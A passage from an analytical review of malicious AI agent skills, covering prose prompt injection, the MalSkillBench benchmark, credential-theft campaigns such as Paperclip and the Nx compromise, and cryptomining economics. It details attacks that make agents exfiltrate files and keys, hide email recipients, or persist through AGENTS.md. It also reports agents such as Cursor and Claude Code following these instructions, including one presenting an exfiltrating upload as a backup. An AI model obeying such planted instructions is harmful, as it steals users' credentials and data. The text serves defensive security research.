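Malicious instructions written in prose can also leave fewer traces than ordinary malware. VirusTotal describes a skill called devinism whose installer adds lines to AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, two files that OpenClaw loads whenever it runs. Those lines may remain after the skill is deleted, and they can keep influencing the agent without a suspicious background process. VirusTotal calls this a "cognitive rootkit", after the malware that hides deep inside an operating system.

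Lines that a skill adds to AGENTS.md are less hidden than a rootkit, because anyone can open the file and read them. But most people would not think to look there after removing the skill. If the agent later deletes or uploads something because of those lines, the action will leave ordinary file or network records, though these will identify the agent as the source, not an unfamiliar program.

### Why prose has no stable signature

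Antivirus software often recognises malware by a signature. The simplest kind is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes its hash, so a hash can only identify exact copies. Other signatures match a distinctive piece of code and can also catch altered versions, because an altered program that records keystrokes still needs code to do so.

Unlike ordinary malware, a malicious instruction has no fixed part. An attacker can ask for a helper program in one sentence, list it in a table of requirements or mention it in a troubleshooting guide, in any language, and a capable model will interpret all of them correctly. In support of this, Yang and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions barely changed Gemini CLI's compliance.

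Trend Micro's case shows the resulting gap in detection. VirusTotal rated the text of the skill as benign, while 26 of its antivirus engines detected the program that the skill led to. VirusTotal's own plugins for agents automatically submit compiled programs for analysis but never submit Markdown or other text, to protect users' private documents (VirusTotal, 2026). An optional setting blocks files, but only if their hashes exactly match those of known malicious files.

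However, attackers have not always needed to change their wording. Unit 42 found two skills, published in May 2026, that reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite with a new server and a different Mac password stealer. By mid-May, ClawHub's automated checks had passed one and returned no verdict on the other, although more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern. The skills sent the agent to a separate web page for the command, so an attacker could replace the malware without editing the skill.

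If a registry blocked every skill that tells an agent to install something from an outside page, it would also block many legitimate skills that need other software to work.

### The same action can be legitimate or hostile

A skill for deploying a website may have a good reason to read the private key used to log in to the server, but a weather skill doesn't. The command that reads the key could be identical in both, so a scanner that checks only the command can't distinguish the two skills.

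Guo and colleagues conclude that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on how its actions relate to the task it advertises. Legitimate skills also run shell commands, install helpers and request access tokens. Many set rules for how the agent should respond, as hostile skills do when they try to take control of the agent.

In the presentation skill that Zhao and colleagues describe, neither part is clearly malicious on its own. Backing up a finished file is a normal last step, and plenty of useful scripts upload files. The harm becomes clear when one reads the two parts together and sees that they send a private presentation to a stranger's server. The same upload would be fine if the user had chosen that server for backups. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that treating every outgoing transfer as an attack would produce false alarms.

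Honest mistakes also make hostile skills harder to identify. In an analysis of a whole skill registry, Unit 42 attributed 81.1% of the cases it classified to developers' oversights, such as errors in documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. Legitimate package installers can look suspicious too, since they may download programs and read settings. But a package's code specifies what it will do, while a skill may leave part of that decision to the agent.

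### How MalSkillBench was built

Guo and colleagues assembled MalSkillBench, a collection of 3,944 malicious skills for testing security scanners. Attackers had published 703 of them, the researchers generated 3,214 with a language model, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The researchers also collected 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless.

These attacks fall into three types, depending on which part of the skill causes the harm. In a code attack, the skill contains harmful code, either in a script or in a code block within the instructions. In a prose attack, the scripts are harmless and the written instructions cause the harm. A mixed attack splits the harmful behavior between the instructions and a script, so neither has to look fully malicious by itself. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to download a file that a script then runs.

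The collection contains fifteen harmful behaviours. Nine, such as credential theft and ransomware, affect the machine or its data and can use any of the three carriers. The other six affect the agent, for instance by replacing its goal or identity, and use only prose. The researchers had 108 combinations to cover after counting the different places to insert an attack.

The researchers generated examples with a version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B that had been modified so it would not refuse. The model received samples from 3,026 malicious PyPI packages or from a collection of 20,961 prompt injection texts, and disguised each attack as a popular real skill. The researchers installed the resulting skill in an isolated container and gave a coding agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. If the attack didn't produce the expected evidence, the model could rewrite it up to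 three times.

This approach copies known attacks into a new format, so the resulting skills were likely to resemble existing malware. The 703 published skills are better evidence of what attackers do.

### What the realizability rates measure

Guo and colleagues use the term realizability for the share of generated skills that passed this test. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 (about 86%) passed.

| Behaviour | Code | Prose | Mixed |
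|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data exfiltration | 92.3% | 83.0% | 98.0% |
| Credential theft | 94.0% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| Remote code execution | 96.1% | 85.4% | 98.0% |
| Malware delivery | 92.1% | 85.7% | 97.8% |
| Persistence | 89.4% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| Remote control of the machine | 92.5% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Ransomware | 100.0% | 79.1% | 98.0% |
| Cryptomining and other resource abuse | 98.7% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
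| Gaining higher permissions | 95.9% | 97.6% | 74.2% |
| Six behaviours aimed at the agent | n/a | 72.0% | n/a |
| **All behaviours** | **94.5%** | **75.8%** | **91.9%** |

In the table, a prose attack passed if the agent either followed it or detected it and refused. It failed only if the agent carried on as normal. The researchers counted refusals because they wanted to confirm that each skill contained a recognisable attack, and a refusal is reasonable evidence of that. The pass rate of about three-quarters therefore doesn't show how often agents obey malicious prose.

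The evidence also differed by carrier. For code and mixed attacks, the researchers monitored files, processes and network connections, and a typical successful sample produced six or seven matching signs. For prose attacks, they checked only what the agent wrote, using keywords and a second model as a judge. The 79.1% figure for prose ransomware therefore doesn't mean that agents encrypted files that often. Some may have agreed to do so, and others may have refused.

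Prose attacks can leave traces in the system's activity. For example, an agent that follows a written instruction to upload a key must read the key and make a network connection. Guo and colleagues say that prose attacks leave no such traces and are hard to detect partly for that reason. This is true of attacks that only change the agent's answers, but the lack of traces in their study seems to result partly from how it tested prose.

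The rates for code are more informative, but a sample passed if it showed just one expected sign. So even the 100% rate for ransomware doesn't mean that every sample finished encrypting its target.

The overall gap between code and prose, almost 19 points, also exaggerates the difference, because most of it comes from the six behaviours aimed at the agent. For the nine behaviours that both can carry, prose passed 88.2% of the time, about six points less than code. Prose passed 89.7% of the time when the attacker built the whole skill around the attack, 74.3% when the attack was a few sentences in an otherwise normal skill, and 62.5% when it was hidden from human readers. Because refusals count as passes, these figures measure how often agents reacted to the text, whether or not they obeyed it.

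### The skills that attackers published

Most of the attacks in the 703 published skills were not new. Of those skills, 609 (86.6%) delivered conventional malware, and 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, often a version of the same openclaw-agent utility as in ClawHavoc. In 33, the skill itself stole credentials, and 18 exfiltrated data. Only 12 (1.7%) attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions.

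Two accounts published 569 of the skills, or 81%. The percentages therefore reflect the habits of a few prolific attackers and could change quickly if one of them changed methods.

The researchers' sampling method probably added to this concentration. They started with skills that security companies had already reported, then searched for others by the same accounts. This is a sensible way to recover deleted skills, but it favours large campaigns that have already been noticed. Security products are also better at detecting malicious programs than malicious instructions written in prose, so attacks made only of prose are more likely to be missing from the sample. The true share of attacks on agents could well be higher than 1.7%, though nobody knows by how much.

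Guo and colleagues also treat the fake prerequisite inconsistently. They use one, in a skill posing as a Google Workspace tool, as an example of prompt injection because its text is written to persuade the agent to install malware. Elsewhere they report that prompt injection is almost absent from the published skills and that code attacks make up the large majority. The classification depends on whether one looks at the text that starts the attack or the program that does the damage, and in most of these skills the attacker needed both.

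### A new delivery route or a new class of attack

Several security companies consider these attacks familiar. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) calls skills a new delivery channel for malware, and its second report says the techniques are old ideas repackaged. Koi says attackers are repeating what they did with npm packages and browser extensions: finding a growing site with few checks, imitating popular names and targeting valuable users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes an August 2026 campaign in similar terms. Attackers copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials.

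Unit 42 argues that skills differ from npm and PyPI packages because an attacker can get past technical barriers by changing how the agent interprets its task. Two skills it found in 2026 support this argument.

The first skill, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price.

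Hidden commissions and market manipulation are old schemes, but neither skill needed to install malware, so an antivirus product would have had little to find. Janus and Simpson call such skills "technically clean but behaviourally compromised" and say that ClawHub's checks tend to miss them.

Guo and colleagues similarly argue that the twelve skills that attacked agents have no counterpart among malicious packages. This is convincing for two skills that rewrote the agent's purpose, telling it to serve a named person's project, collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them. It is less convincing for project-init, which added a hook so that every new Claude Code session would download and run the attacker's code. Malicious npm packages have also installed Claude Code hooks, and ordinary malware has long restarted itself when a user logs in.

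Some of the most unusual examples may not be criminal. Devinism's creator describes it as a harmless demonstration. VirusTotal also found a skill called wake-up, which encourages agents to recruit other agents and check a server for new instructions every four hours. VirusTotal thinks this skill is probably an art project or a social experiment.

On the current evidence, most of these attacks deliver old malware by a new route, as some companies argue. Novel attacks exist but are rare. Attackers have a good reason to keep using conventional programs, which behave the same way whichever model the victim's agent uses. That could change if registries get better at blocking these programs, because attackers would then have more to gain from using written instructions alone, even though some agents would ignore them.

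## Theft of credentials, code and files

Most confirmed malicious skills seem to be meant to steal something. The programs that ClawHavoc installed took passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and Liu and colleagues found that 107 of their 157 malicious skills targeted credentials. A credential is anything that proves someone's identity to a computer, such as a password, a private key or an access token. Other attackers want source code or private documents.

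### From finding a secret to sending it out

A theft has four stages. The agent, or a program it starts, finds valuable data, reads it, gathers it and sends it to the attacker.

Credentials are easy to find because developers' tools keep them in standard places. The keys for logging in to servers are usually in one hidden folder, the keys for each cloud service are in another, and many projects keep their database passwords in a file named .env. A program can check a fixed list of these places, but an agent might also notice a password someone left in their meeting notes.

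If the agent reads a key itself, the key becomes part of its prompt and goes to the company that runs the model. This is already a leak, even though the attacker has gained nothing yet. If a script reads the key instead, the model may never see it and is less likely to detect a problem.

The thief then usually bundles the data with details about the machine, which help show what each credential gives access to. Credentials are short, so hundreds fit in one small web request. A whole project is larger, but developers routinely send whole projects to outside servers.

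Liu and colleagues describe a skill, Flow Nexus, that went through all four stages. Described as a tool for automating workflows, it searched the folders that hold server and cloud keys, collected credentials from the session's settings, and sent them to an address presented as an analytics service.

Other malicious skills steal data as the user works with it, without having to search the disk. One email skill in the same study told agents to add the attacker as a hidden recipient and not to mention it. Another skill, Plan Refine, redirected all of Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server, which would have received every prompt along with any code or documents in it.

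### What a thief can do next

Stolen credentials differ in what they open and in how easily the owner can cancel them.

| What the thief takes | What the thief can do with it | Can the owner cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | Log in to the developer's servers, and often to code repositories | Yes, on each server that accepts the key |
| Cloud keys | Copy stored data, change or delete systems, run machines at the owner's expense | Yes |
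| GitHub and similar tokens | Read private repositories and, with some tokens, change the code | Yes |
| Package-registry tokens | Publish malicious versions of the developer's packages | Yes, but people may already have installed those versions |
| Project .env files | Enter databases, payment services and email services | Yes, one service at a time |
| Wallet secrets | Transfer the cryptocurrency | No, the owner can only move the money first |
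| Source code and documents | Sell them, demand a ransom, look for passwords and weaknesses | No |
| The agent's own login | Use the model at the victim's expense | Yes |

Liu and colleagues found skills that looked for the GitHub token and for a newer target, the token a coding agent uses to log in to Anthropic's services.

Theft can also lead to extortion. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes a case connected to a compromise of npm packages in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. The attackers did not get into customers' production systems, and an outside investigator found no sign that they had altered the code Grafana delivers to users.

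Source code is a realistic target for an instruction file because agents often have permission to upload it. In *007*, researchers at the security company Mitiga wrote a skill for the coding agent Cursor that gave good advice on testing software. Its last steps told the agent to push the entire project to a stranger's public repository, and a final checklist made the agent confirm the upload before it treated the task as finished. Cursor wrote the tests and then uploaded the project to that repository.

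Mitiga calls this theft silent, which overstates it a little. The user still had to respond four times, and in the first run Cursor did not fully comply. The researchers then asked Cursor to rewrite the skill to need less interaction, and it did. A victim is unlikely to ask for this, but an attacker could do so before publishing the skill.

### Why theft suits an agent

Agents routinely read files and contact outside servers, so neither action looks unusual by itself. Copying also leaves the victim's files in place, so nothing appears to be missing. A thief doesn't need administrator rights, and one successful run is enough. A cryptomining program earns money only while it runs, but a copied key works until someone revokes it, even if the user has deleted the skill.

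A transfer to a stranger's server may still look irrelevant to the user's request, as it perhaps did to Qwen Code. Attackers can avoid this by giving the transfer a reason that fits the task, as Flow Nexus did with its analytics.

### The backup script in the presentation skill

The presentation skill that uploads the user's file as a "backup" was a researchers' demonstration. Zhao and colleagues present it as a real-world skill, but they cite a public repository belonging to Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), whose paper *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* explains the attack.

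Schmotz and colleagues took a skill that Anthropic publishes for editing PowerPoint files and added a backup script, with an instruction to run it after each edit. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Claude Code changed the slide, ran the script and told the user that it had made a backup, but the script had sent the presentation to an outside server.

To find the theft, a reviewer has to trace the file from the instructions into the script. The instructions don't include the backup's destination, and the script contains the server's address but no mention of presentations. Zhao and colleagues automate this tracing by translating the instructions into simple program steps and joining them to the steps in the code.

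The reviewer also needs to know whether the user's company approved the server. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a written policy on sending data to servers in some runs of their test set, *Skill-Inject*. Data theft is the largest category of attack in these tests.

The demonstration also depended on the user allowing Claude Code to run Python commands without asking again. The researchers chose that option when Claude Code asked for permission while editing the slide. Their approval usually covered the upload too, because the backup script was also a Python command. The test dates from October 2025, before auto mode became the default, so it doesn't show how Claude Code would handle the same skill today.

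A very similar skill is among the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Full Upload Injected PPTX copies a legitimate presentation skill almost word for word and adds three lines that tell the agent to run a backup script with the same name as the one in the demonstration. The skill may well be the demonstration itself. agent-skills.cc's *Promptinject Agent Skills* (2026), an entry in a public directory, lists the researchers' repository among ordinary Claude skills, with a warning that it is for security research only. Registries that index public code can include such tests automatically, so counts of malicious skills may include some that were never meant for real attacks.

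### How Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues first searched all 98,380 skills for fourteen suspicious patterns, such as code that collects access tokens or instructions for the agent to hide something. They matched patterns in the scripts automatically and had GPT-5.2 read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the total.

The researchers then ran every candidate skill in an isolated container stocked with decoy credentials, fake keys planted to detect theft. They recorded each skill's network connections and file access over three to five runs, with a limit of 60 seconds. Many legitimate skills read an access key to use a service, so reading one is weak evidence of theft, but sending a decoy to an undocumented server is much stronger evidence.

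In these tests, 762 skills behaved suspiciously. Some sent out a decoy, while others made unexplained connections, ran disguised code or tried to gain higher permissions. Two researchers reviewed each of these skills and confirmed it as malicious only if both agreed. They reported the 157 confirmed skills, and the registries have since removed all of them.

Of these, 58 (36.9%) both harvested credentials and sent data to an outside server. Liu and colleagues treat the combination as a sign of intent, since either behaviour can be innocent alone. They also report that the two occur together more often than chance would predict, but the evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.02 and the study had 91 pairs of patterns to compare. The figure of 58 probably understates theft, because many of the other skills downloaded further code, which could send data itself.

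The researchers divide most of the malicious skills into two groups. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run outside code but don't try to override the agent's instructions. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" try to override the agent's instructions but don't download and run outside code. Another eight skills do both, and 23 do neither.

These names are slightly misleading because the researchers sorted the skills by technique, not by what they stole. Data Thieves were much more likely to harvest credentials, but a skill could be placed in that group without taking anything. Liu and colleagues also say the hijackers aim for control rather than theft, yet one of their examples of hijacking is the email skill that copies messages to an attacker.

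Much of the larger group came from the actor who published 54.1% of the malicious skills from a template. These 85 skills imitated brands in fifteen industries, from finance to healthcare, and shared 26 identical lines. In those lines, the actor assured users that their credentials would never leave the machine, but the skills fetched and ran code from the actor's server. The published figures imply that this actor produced at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves. The split between the two groups may therefore reflect this actor's template more than attackers' general behavior.

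The total of 157 is a minimum even among the candidates, because a skill that waits longer than a minute before acting would have gone undetected. The researchers checked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates by hand and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates.

The paper also reports that 93.2% of this sample contained "dormant triggers", meaning code that hadn't activated during the test. It seems unlikely that these were all attacks, because most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but weren't confirmed as malicious were harmless tools, such as password managers. If they were all attacks, the true total would be in the thousands.

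Later searches found different rates of malicious skills. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 among 66,157 skills on ClawHub, about 0.9%. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from three registries, including ClawHub, and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1%. They looked mainly for malicious instructions and excluded most code-based attacks, which probably explains part of the gap.

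### The Paperclip campaign

Liu and colleagues examined the registries at a single point in time. A campaign in July 2026 showed that such a check can miss an attack, because the attacker's skills were harmless when they first appeared.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which targeted users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On 2 July, someone registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names similar to Paperclip's and copied the project's entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July, the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were on skills.sh, a large registry run by the software company Vercel.

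On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup document. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, but they sent the agent to this document whenever Paperclip needed installing. In it, the attacker claimed to describe the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a command that downloaded, ran and then deleted a program.

The program checked 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine, or 108 on Windows. It looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, GitHub and package-registry tokens, database passwords, .env files and the settings of AI coding tools. It bundled what it found with details of the machine and sent everything to the attacker in one web request.

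The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the skills instructed agents to search for the keys. In Zenity Labs' more detailed account, the agent only had to follow a setup instruction, and a conventional program stole them. This is malware delivery, much like ClawHavoc, except that the attacker first waited for the skills to gain users.

The same attacker put versions of the program on PyPI, where security researchers identified the first malicious package in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills, however, stayed available for three weeks after they turned malicious. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within twelve hours of its report. Unlike skill registries, PyPI has had many years to attract people who check new packages.

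### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. TechRadar used that figure in a headline about malicious skills "hitting more victims than ever", although its article explains that installs are not unique users. The number of victims could be far lower.

The registry counts installs, not people, so someone who installs a skill on two machines may count twice. The 1.7 million total also adds up the installs of every skill in the family. Six of these skills were trending on 11 July, and Zenity Labs later saw individual counters close to 300,000. The similar counts suggest that people often installed the skills as a set. If everyone had installed all six, the total would represent fewer than 300,000 people.

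Many of those users may never have run the malicious program either. The agent had a reason to open the setup document only if the user wanted to install Paperclip, although the attacker's copy of Paperclip contained other ways to start the theft. Some people installed the skills while they were still clean, but this makes little difference because the skills had only 46,600 installs on the day they were changed.

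The download counts may be unreliable. Mitiga warns that attackers can use fake accounts to inflate a skill's count, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. It watched the program collect credentials in its own test environment, which proves that the attack worked there but not how often it succeeded elsewhere. Zenity sells security products for agents and announced the findings together with a free tool for testing skills (Zenity, 2026). In the same announcement, it mentions dozens of other malicious skills, including one that had more than 250,000 installs and went unnoticed for several months, though the same doubts apply to that figure.

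### The Nx compromise

The effects of an earlier theft are much easier to measure because the thieves posted what they stole in public. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with millions of downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it on npm. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner writes that the attackers kept publishing these versions for four hours. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the versions stayed online for just over five hours.

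The malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, .env files and private keys, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. It also checked whether the developer had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q installed. If so, it started the agent with its approval prompts turned off and prompted it to search for the same kinds of data. Kurmi calls this the first known case in which attackers used developers' own AI assistants against them in this way.

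The agents had a limited part in the theft. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a post on a personal blog, notes that the attackers used the prompt only to get a list of file locations, and ordinary code then read and sent the files. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the AI search succeeded in hundreds of cases and that the AI companies' safeguards sometimes blocked it. But Wiz also saw thousands of public repositories containing stolen data, so most of the thefts probably didn't depend on an agent.

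The malware used the victims' tokens to create these repositories in their own GitHub accounts. The stolen data therefore went to a site that developers connect to every day, and anyone who found a repository could copy the data. CyberMaterial's *AI weaponized Nx supply chain attack* reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets, including more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens.

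Two days later, attackers used some of those tokens to log in as the victims and make private repositories public, as Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* describes. The theft of thousands of credentials had begun with one stolen publishing token.

In the Nx attack, unlike the others in this section, the attackers already had code running on the machine and used it to give instructions to an agent. An agent that refused every time would therefore have stopped only part of the theft. Attackers could put the same search request in an instruction file without using a malicious package, but the attack would then depend on the agent's compliance from the start.

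### Where theft fails

A thief gets nothing if the agent can't reach anything worth stealing. The program in the Paperclip campaign recorded which of its target files were missing. Nearly all of them would be missing on a new machine or in a container that holds only one project. A passphrase on an SSH key also helps, because a stolen copy of the key is useless without it.

Credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do later. The attackers who exposed private repositories after the Nx compromise used tokens that were about two days old, and a token that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Nx has since adopted Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces the stored publishing token with a temporary credential for each release. Quick expiry gives less protection against an attacker who uses a credential automatically within minutes, and none for stolen source code or documents.

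Blocking outbound traffic can stop the upload of stolen data. When Schmotz and colleagues tried their presentation skill in the web version of Claude, the upload failed because the system allowed connections only to sites that distribute software packages. They then changed the skill so that Claude's answer included a link whose address contained a password from the presentation. The password would leak only if the user clicked the link.

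A network limit also doesn't stop data from being sent to permitted sites. The Nx malware and Mitiga's testing skill both sent data to GitHub, which few software companies could block without stopping their developers from working.

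## Cryptomining and other theft of computing resources

Even if a machine holds no valuable files or keys, an attacker can make money by using its processor, usually for cryptomining, which earns cryptocurrency in return for computing work. But a good laptop earns about 20 cents a day, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an instruction file or skill installing a miner on a real user's machine.

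### What a miner needs

A cryptocurrency such as Monero keeps its record of payments on many computers, and miners compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block. Each miner repeats a calculation called a hash, with slightly different inputs, until a result meets a target. The first to succeed receives newly issued coins and, as Glassnode's *Fundamentals of Proof-of-Work Mining* explains for Bitcoin, the fees that users paid. A miner's chance of winning depends on its hash rate, the number of hashes it calculates per second.

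An attacker therefore needs a mining program, many hours of processor time and a network connection. A language model is far too slow to calculate the hashes itself, so the agent would have to download or write a miner and leave it running. The agent might set up the miner in a minute, but the attacker stops earning when the user closes the laptop or deletes the container. By contrast, stealing data may take only a single upload, as in the Paperclip campaign.

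### What a laptop and a GPU server earn

A miner's expected income is its share of the network's work multiplied by the value of the new coins:

daily income = (machine's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per day × price

A laptop with an M4 Pro, a chip in Apple's more expensive models, earns about $0.20 a day mining Monero. Kryptex's *Apple M4 Pro CPU* lists the chip at 6,820 hashes per second, about one millionth of the 6.8 billion per second that WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* lists for the whole network in early November 2026. According to the same page, the network issued 0.61 coins about every two minutes, or 436 a day. *Monero’s Delisting Nightmare Continues* (Belov, 2026) reports a price of $446.54 per coin on 26 November.

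That comes to $71 for a year of nonstop mining. An attacker who wanted $100 a day would need more than 500 such laptops mining around the clock. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, each victim would pay about 11 cents a day for the electricity. Laptops earn so little partly because they compete with purpose-built machines. WhatToMine lists one that does the work of almost 150 such laptops.

Graphics cards (GPUs) can earn more from other coins. Miners of Pearl, a coin launched in April 2026, do the matrix multiplication that AI models also depend on (Tom's Hardware, *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*). MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* puts the income from an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card, at $6.91 a day. The table compares that card with the laptop and with the fastest AMD processor in MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining*. MiningBoard doesn't list the card's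 hash rate, so the Pearl shares are calculated from its income figure.

| Machine | Coin | Share of the network, per million | Coins issued a day | Price | Income a day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laptop with an M4 Pro | Monero | 1.0 | 436 | $446.54 | $0.20 |
| Large AMD processor | Monero | 13.5 | 436 | $446.54 | $2.63 |
| One RTX 5090 | Pearl | 10.5 | 1.18 million | $0.56 | $6.91 |
| Server with eight RTX 5090s | Pearl | 84 | 1.18 million | $0.56 | $55 |

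These incomes can change quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that an RTX 5090's daily revenue from Pearl halved to $17.19 in the weeks after the launch, and MiningBoard gives a lower figure. Monero lost 15% of its value in under five hours on 26 November, after the exchange KuCoin said it would stop trading the coin. Another exchange, MEXC, had stopped nine days earlier, so miners have fewer places to sell. WhatToMine's figures imply a Monero price of about $609 at the start of the month, when the laptop would have earned 27 cents a day. But a tenfold rise in the price would bring the laptop's income to only about $2 a day.

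Renting a server to mine cryptocurrency makes little sense for anyone who pays the bill, so it mostly appeals to people using someone else's account. MiningBoard estimates that the owner of an RTX 5090 can make up to $12.39 a day by renting it out for AI work, compared with $5.71 from mining after electricity costs.

### How mining compares with one stolen cloud key

The resale price of a stolen cloud key is hard to estimate because the key might open an almost empty test account or a company's main systems, and it becomes worthless when the owner cancels it. But even a key sold for $10 would earn a thief as much as the laptop would by mining nonstop for 51 days.

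A key that can start GPU servers is worth far more than mining on the laptop. For the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, MiningBoard lists a daily profit of $7.16 from mining and $53.11 from renting it out. For a version of the chip that fits a standard expansion slot, it lists $8.57 and $21.16. The rental figures differ widely, so they are only a rough guide. Even at the lower one, renting out one H100 for a day earns as much as 108 days of mining on the laptop.

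Suppose a thief runs eight H100s on a victim's account for a month before anyone notices. On these figures, the thief would make roughly $1,700 to $2,100 from mining, while the victim would lose computing time worth between $5,000 and $13,000. The thief would make more by selling the computing time to someone who wants to run AI models, though a buyer would presumably expect a large discount.

The thief may not find any GPUs available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A shortage makes stolen GPU time more valuable but also harder to get. Cloud companies also often limit how many GPUs an account can run.

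### Why a victim is likely to notice

Mining keeps a processor busy for as long as it runs. On a laptop, the fans get louder, the battery drains and other programs slow down. Kryptex lists the M4 Pro as using 46 watts while mining, and a developer would probably feel the heat. Developers also know how to list the programs that are using the processor. An attacker could make the miner do less work, but would earn proportionally less.

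Mining software can also be detected by its network connection. The laptop in the table would find a Monero block by itself only about once every four years. Monero.how's *Monero mining calculator* describes such payouts as extremely "lumpy", which is why most small miners join a pool. A pool combines the work of many machines and pays each miner a share, but the mining software has to stay connected to the pool.

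Six pools provide about 92% of Monero's hash rate, according to WhatToMine's list. A company can therefore watch for connections to a short list of well-known addresses that few employees have reason to contact. This won't catch every miner, since a miner doesn't have to use a large public pool, but it is much easier than spotting a stolen project being uploaded to GitHub.

### Better targets than a laptop

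Cryptomining in a cloud account makes no fan noise that the owner could hear, so the first sign of trouble may be an unexpected charge. A company that already spends heavily on computing could overlook that charge for some time. The attacker also doesn't need to keep anything running on the developer's machine.

Build servers, which compile and test a team's code automatically, are also attractive targets for cryptomining. They are often fast, people expect them to be busy, and nobody sits in front of them. An agent working there usually can't stop to ask a person for approval. However, many teams delete the build environment after each job, which would leave a miner only a few minutes to run. A build server may also hold tokens for publishing software, and the Nx compromise showed how much damage a thief can do with one.

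Paid access to AI models is a newer target. A thief with a developer's model key can send requests at the developer's expense or sell the access to others. The computing takes place on the model company's servers, so it doesn't heat up the victim's laptop. Liu and colleagues found skills that looked for Anthropic login tokens, and Forever Security got Claude Code to send its login token to another server. Either could have led to this kind of theft. A fixed-price subscription stops or slows down at its usage limit, but charges on a key billed by use can grow until they reach a spending cap.

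Published accounts of credential theft tend to describe what thieves took in much more detail than what they did with it, so it is unclear how often someone uses keys stolen through skills to get computing at the owner's expense.

### The missing evidence of mining

A skill that mines cryptocurrency would not be hard to make. Guo and colleagues built test skills to abuse computing resources, and almost all of the code-based ones showed some sign of doing so, though this category of abuse includes flooding other sites with traffic and overloading the machine as well as mining.

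There is much less evidence from real attacks. In their text, Guo and colleagues assign 694 of the 703 malicious skills they collected to other kinds of behaviour, so at most nine (1.3%) could have been classed as resource abuse, and possibly none were. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues summarise what the 76 malicious skills they identified did, with examples such as credential theft, backdoors and data exfiltration, but don't mention mining in that summary.

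These counts could include some miners under malware delivery, but the programs researchers have examined, such as Atomic Stealer, mostly steal data.

Attackers have little financial reason to mine cryptocurrency on a developer's laptop. An attacker who can run a program there can copy a wallet or a cloud key in seconds, and a miner would add only a few cents a day while making the victim more likely to investigate. Mining makes more sense on machines that hold nothing worth stealing. It also pays the attacker directly, without the need to find a buyer for stolen data.

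### Theft from people who own cryptocurrency

Many malicious skills steal cryptocurrency that the victim already has, rather than mining new coins. Guo and colleagues count 247 skills (35% of the 703) that target wallets, the recovery phrases that unlock them, or particular currencies such as Solana and Ethereum. More than half of these directly harvest keys or other credentials. One account published 78% of the 247, so the total reflects one attacker's output more than the number of people doing this.

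Unit 42 describes a separate group of skills that posed as tools for betting on bitcoin's price. The skills sent the private keys of users' wallets to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram, and the attacker could then empty the wallets. Unlike cryptomining, this theft does not depend on the speed of the victim's computer.

Somalkar and Regalado (2026), in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, describe how attackers used fake AI personas to promote malicious skills, such as bob-p2p, to other agents. According to SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered*, attackers presented bob-p2p as a marketplace for software services. The skill had agents store the private keys of Solana wallets as plain text and buy worthless $BOB tokens, with the payment going to the attacker's systems.

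None of these skills needed the victim's processing power, though a headline about a "crypto" attack on agents can easily suggest mining. Most of them would have done little harm to someone who owned no cryptocurrency.

### Skills that put agents to work

A few skills use the agent itself as the resource. The letssendit skill had agents pay into its operator's wallet before a token launch, and it also relied on many agents taking part. According to Unit 42, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real public interest, which would let the operator sell at a higher price. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost.

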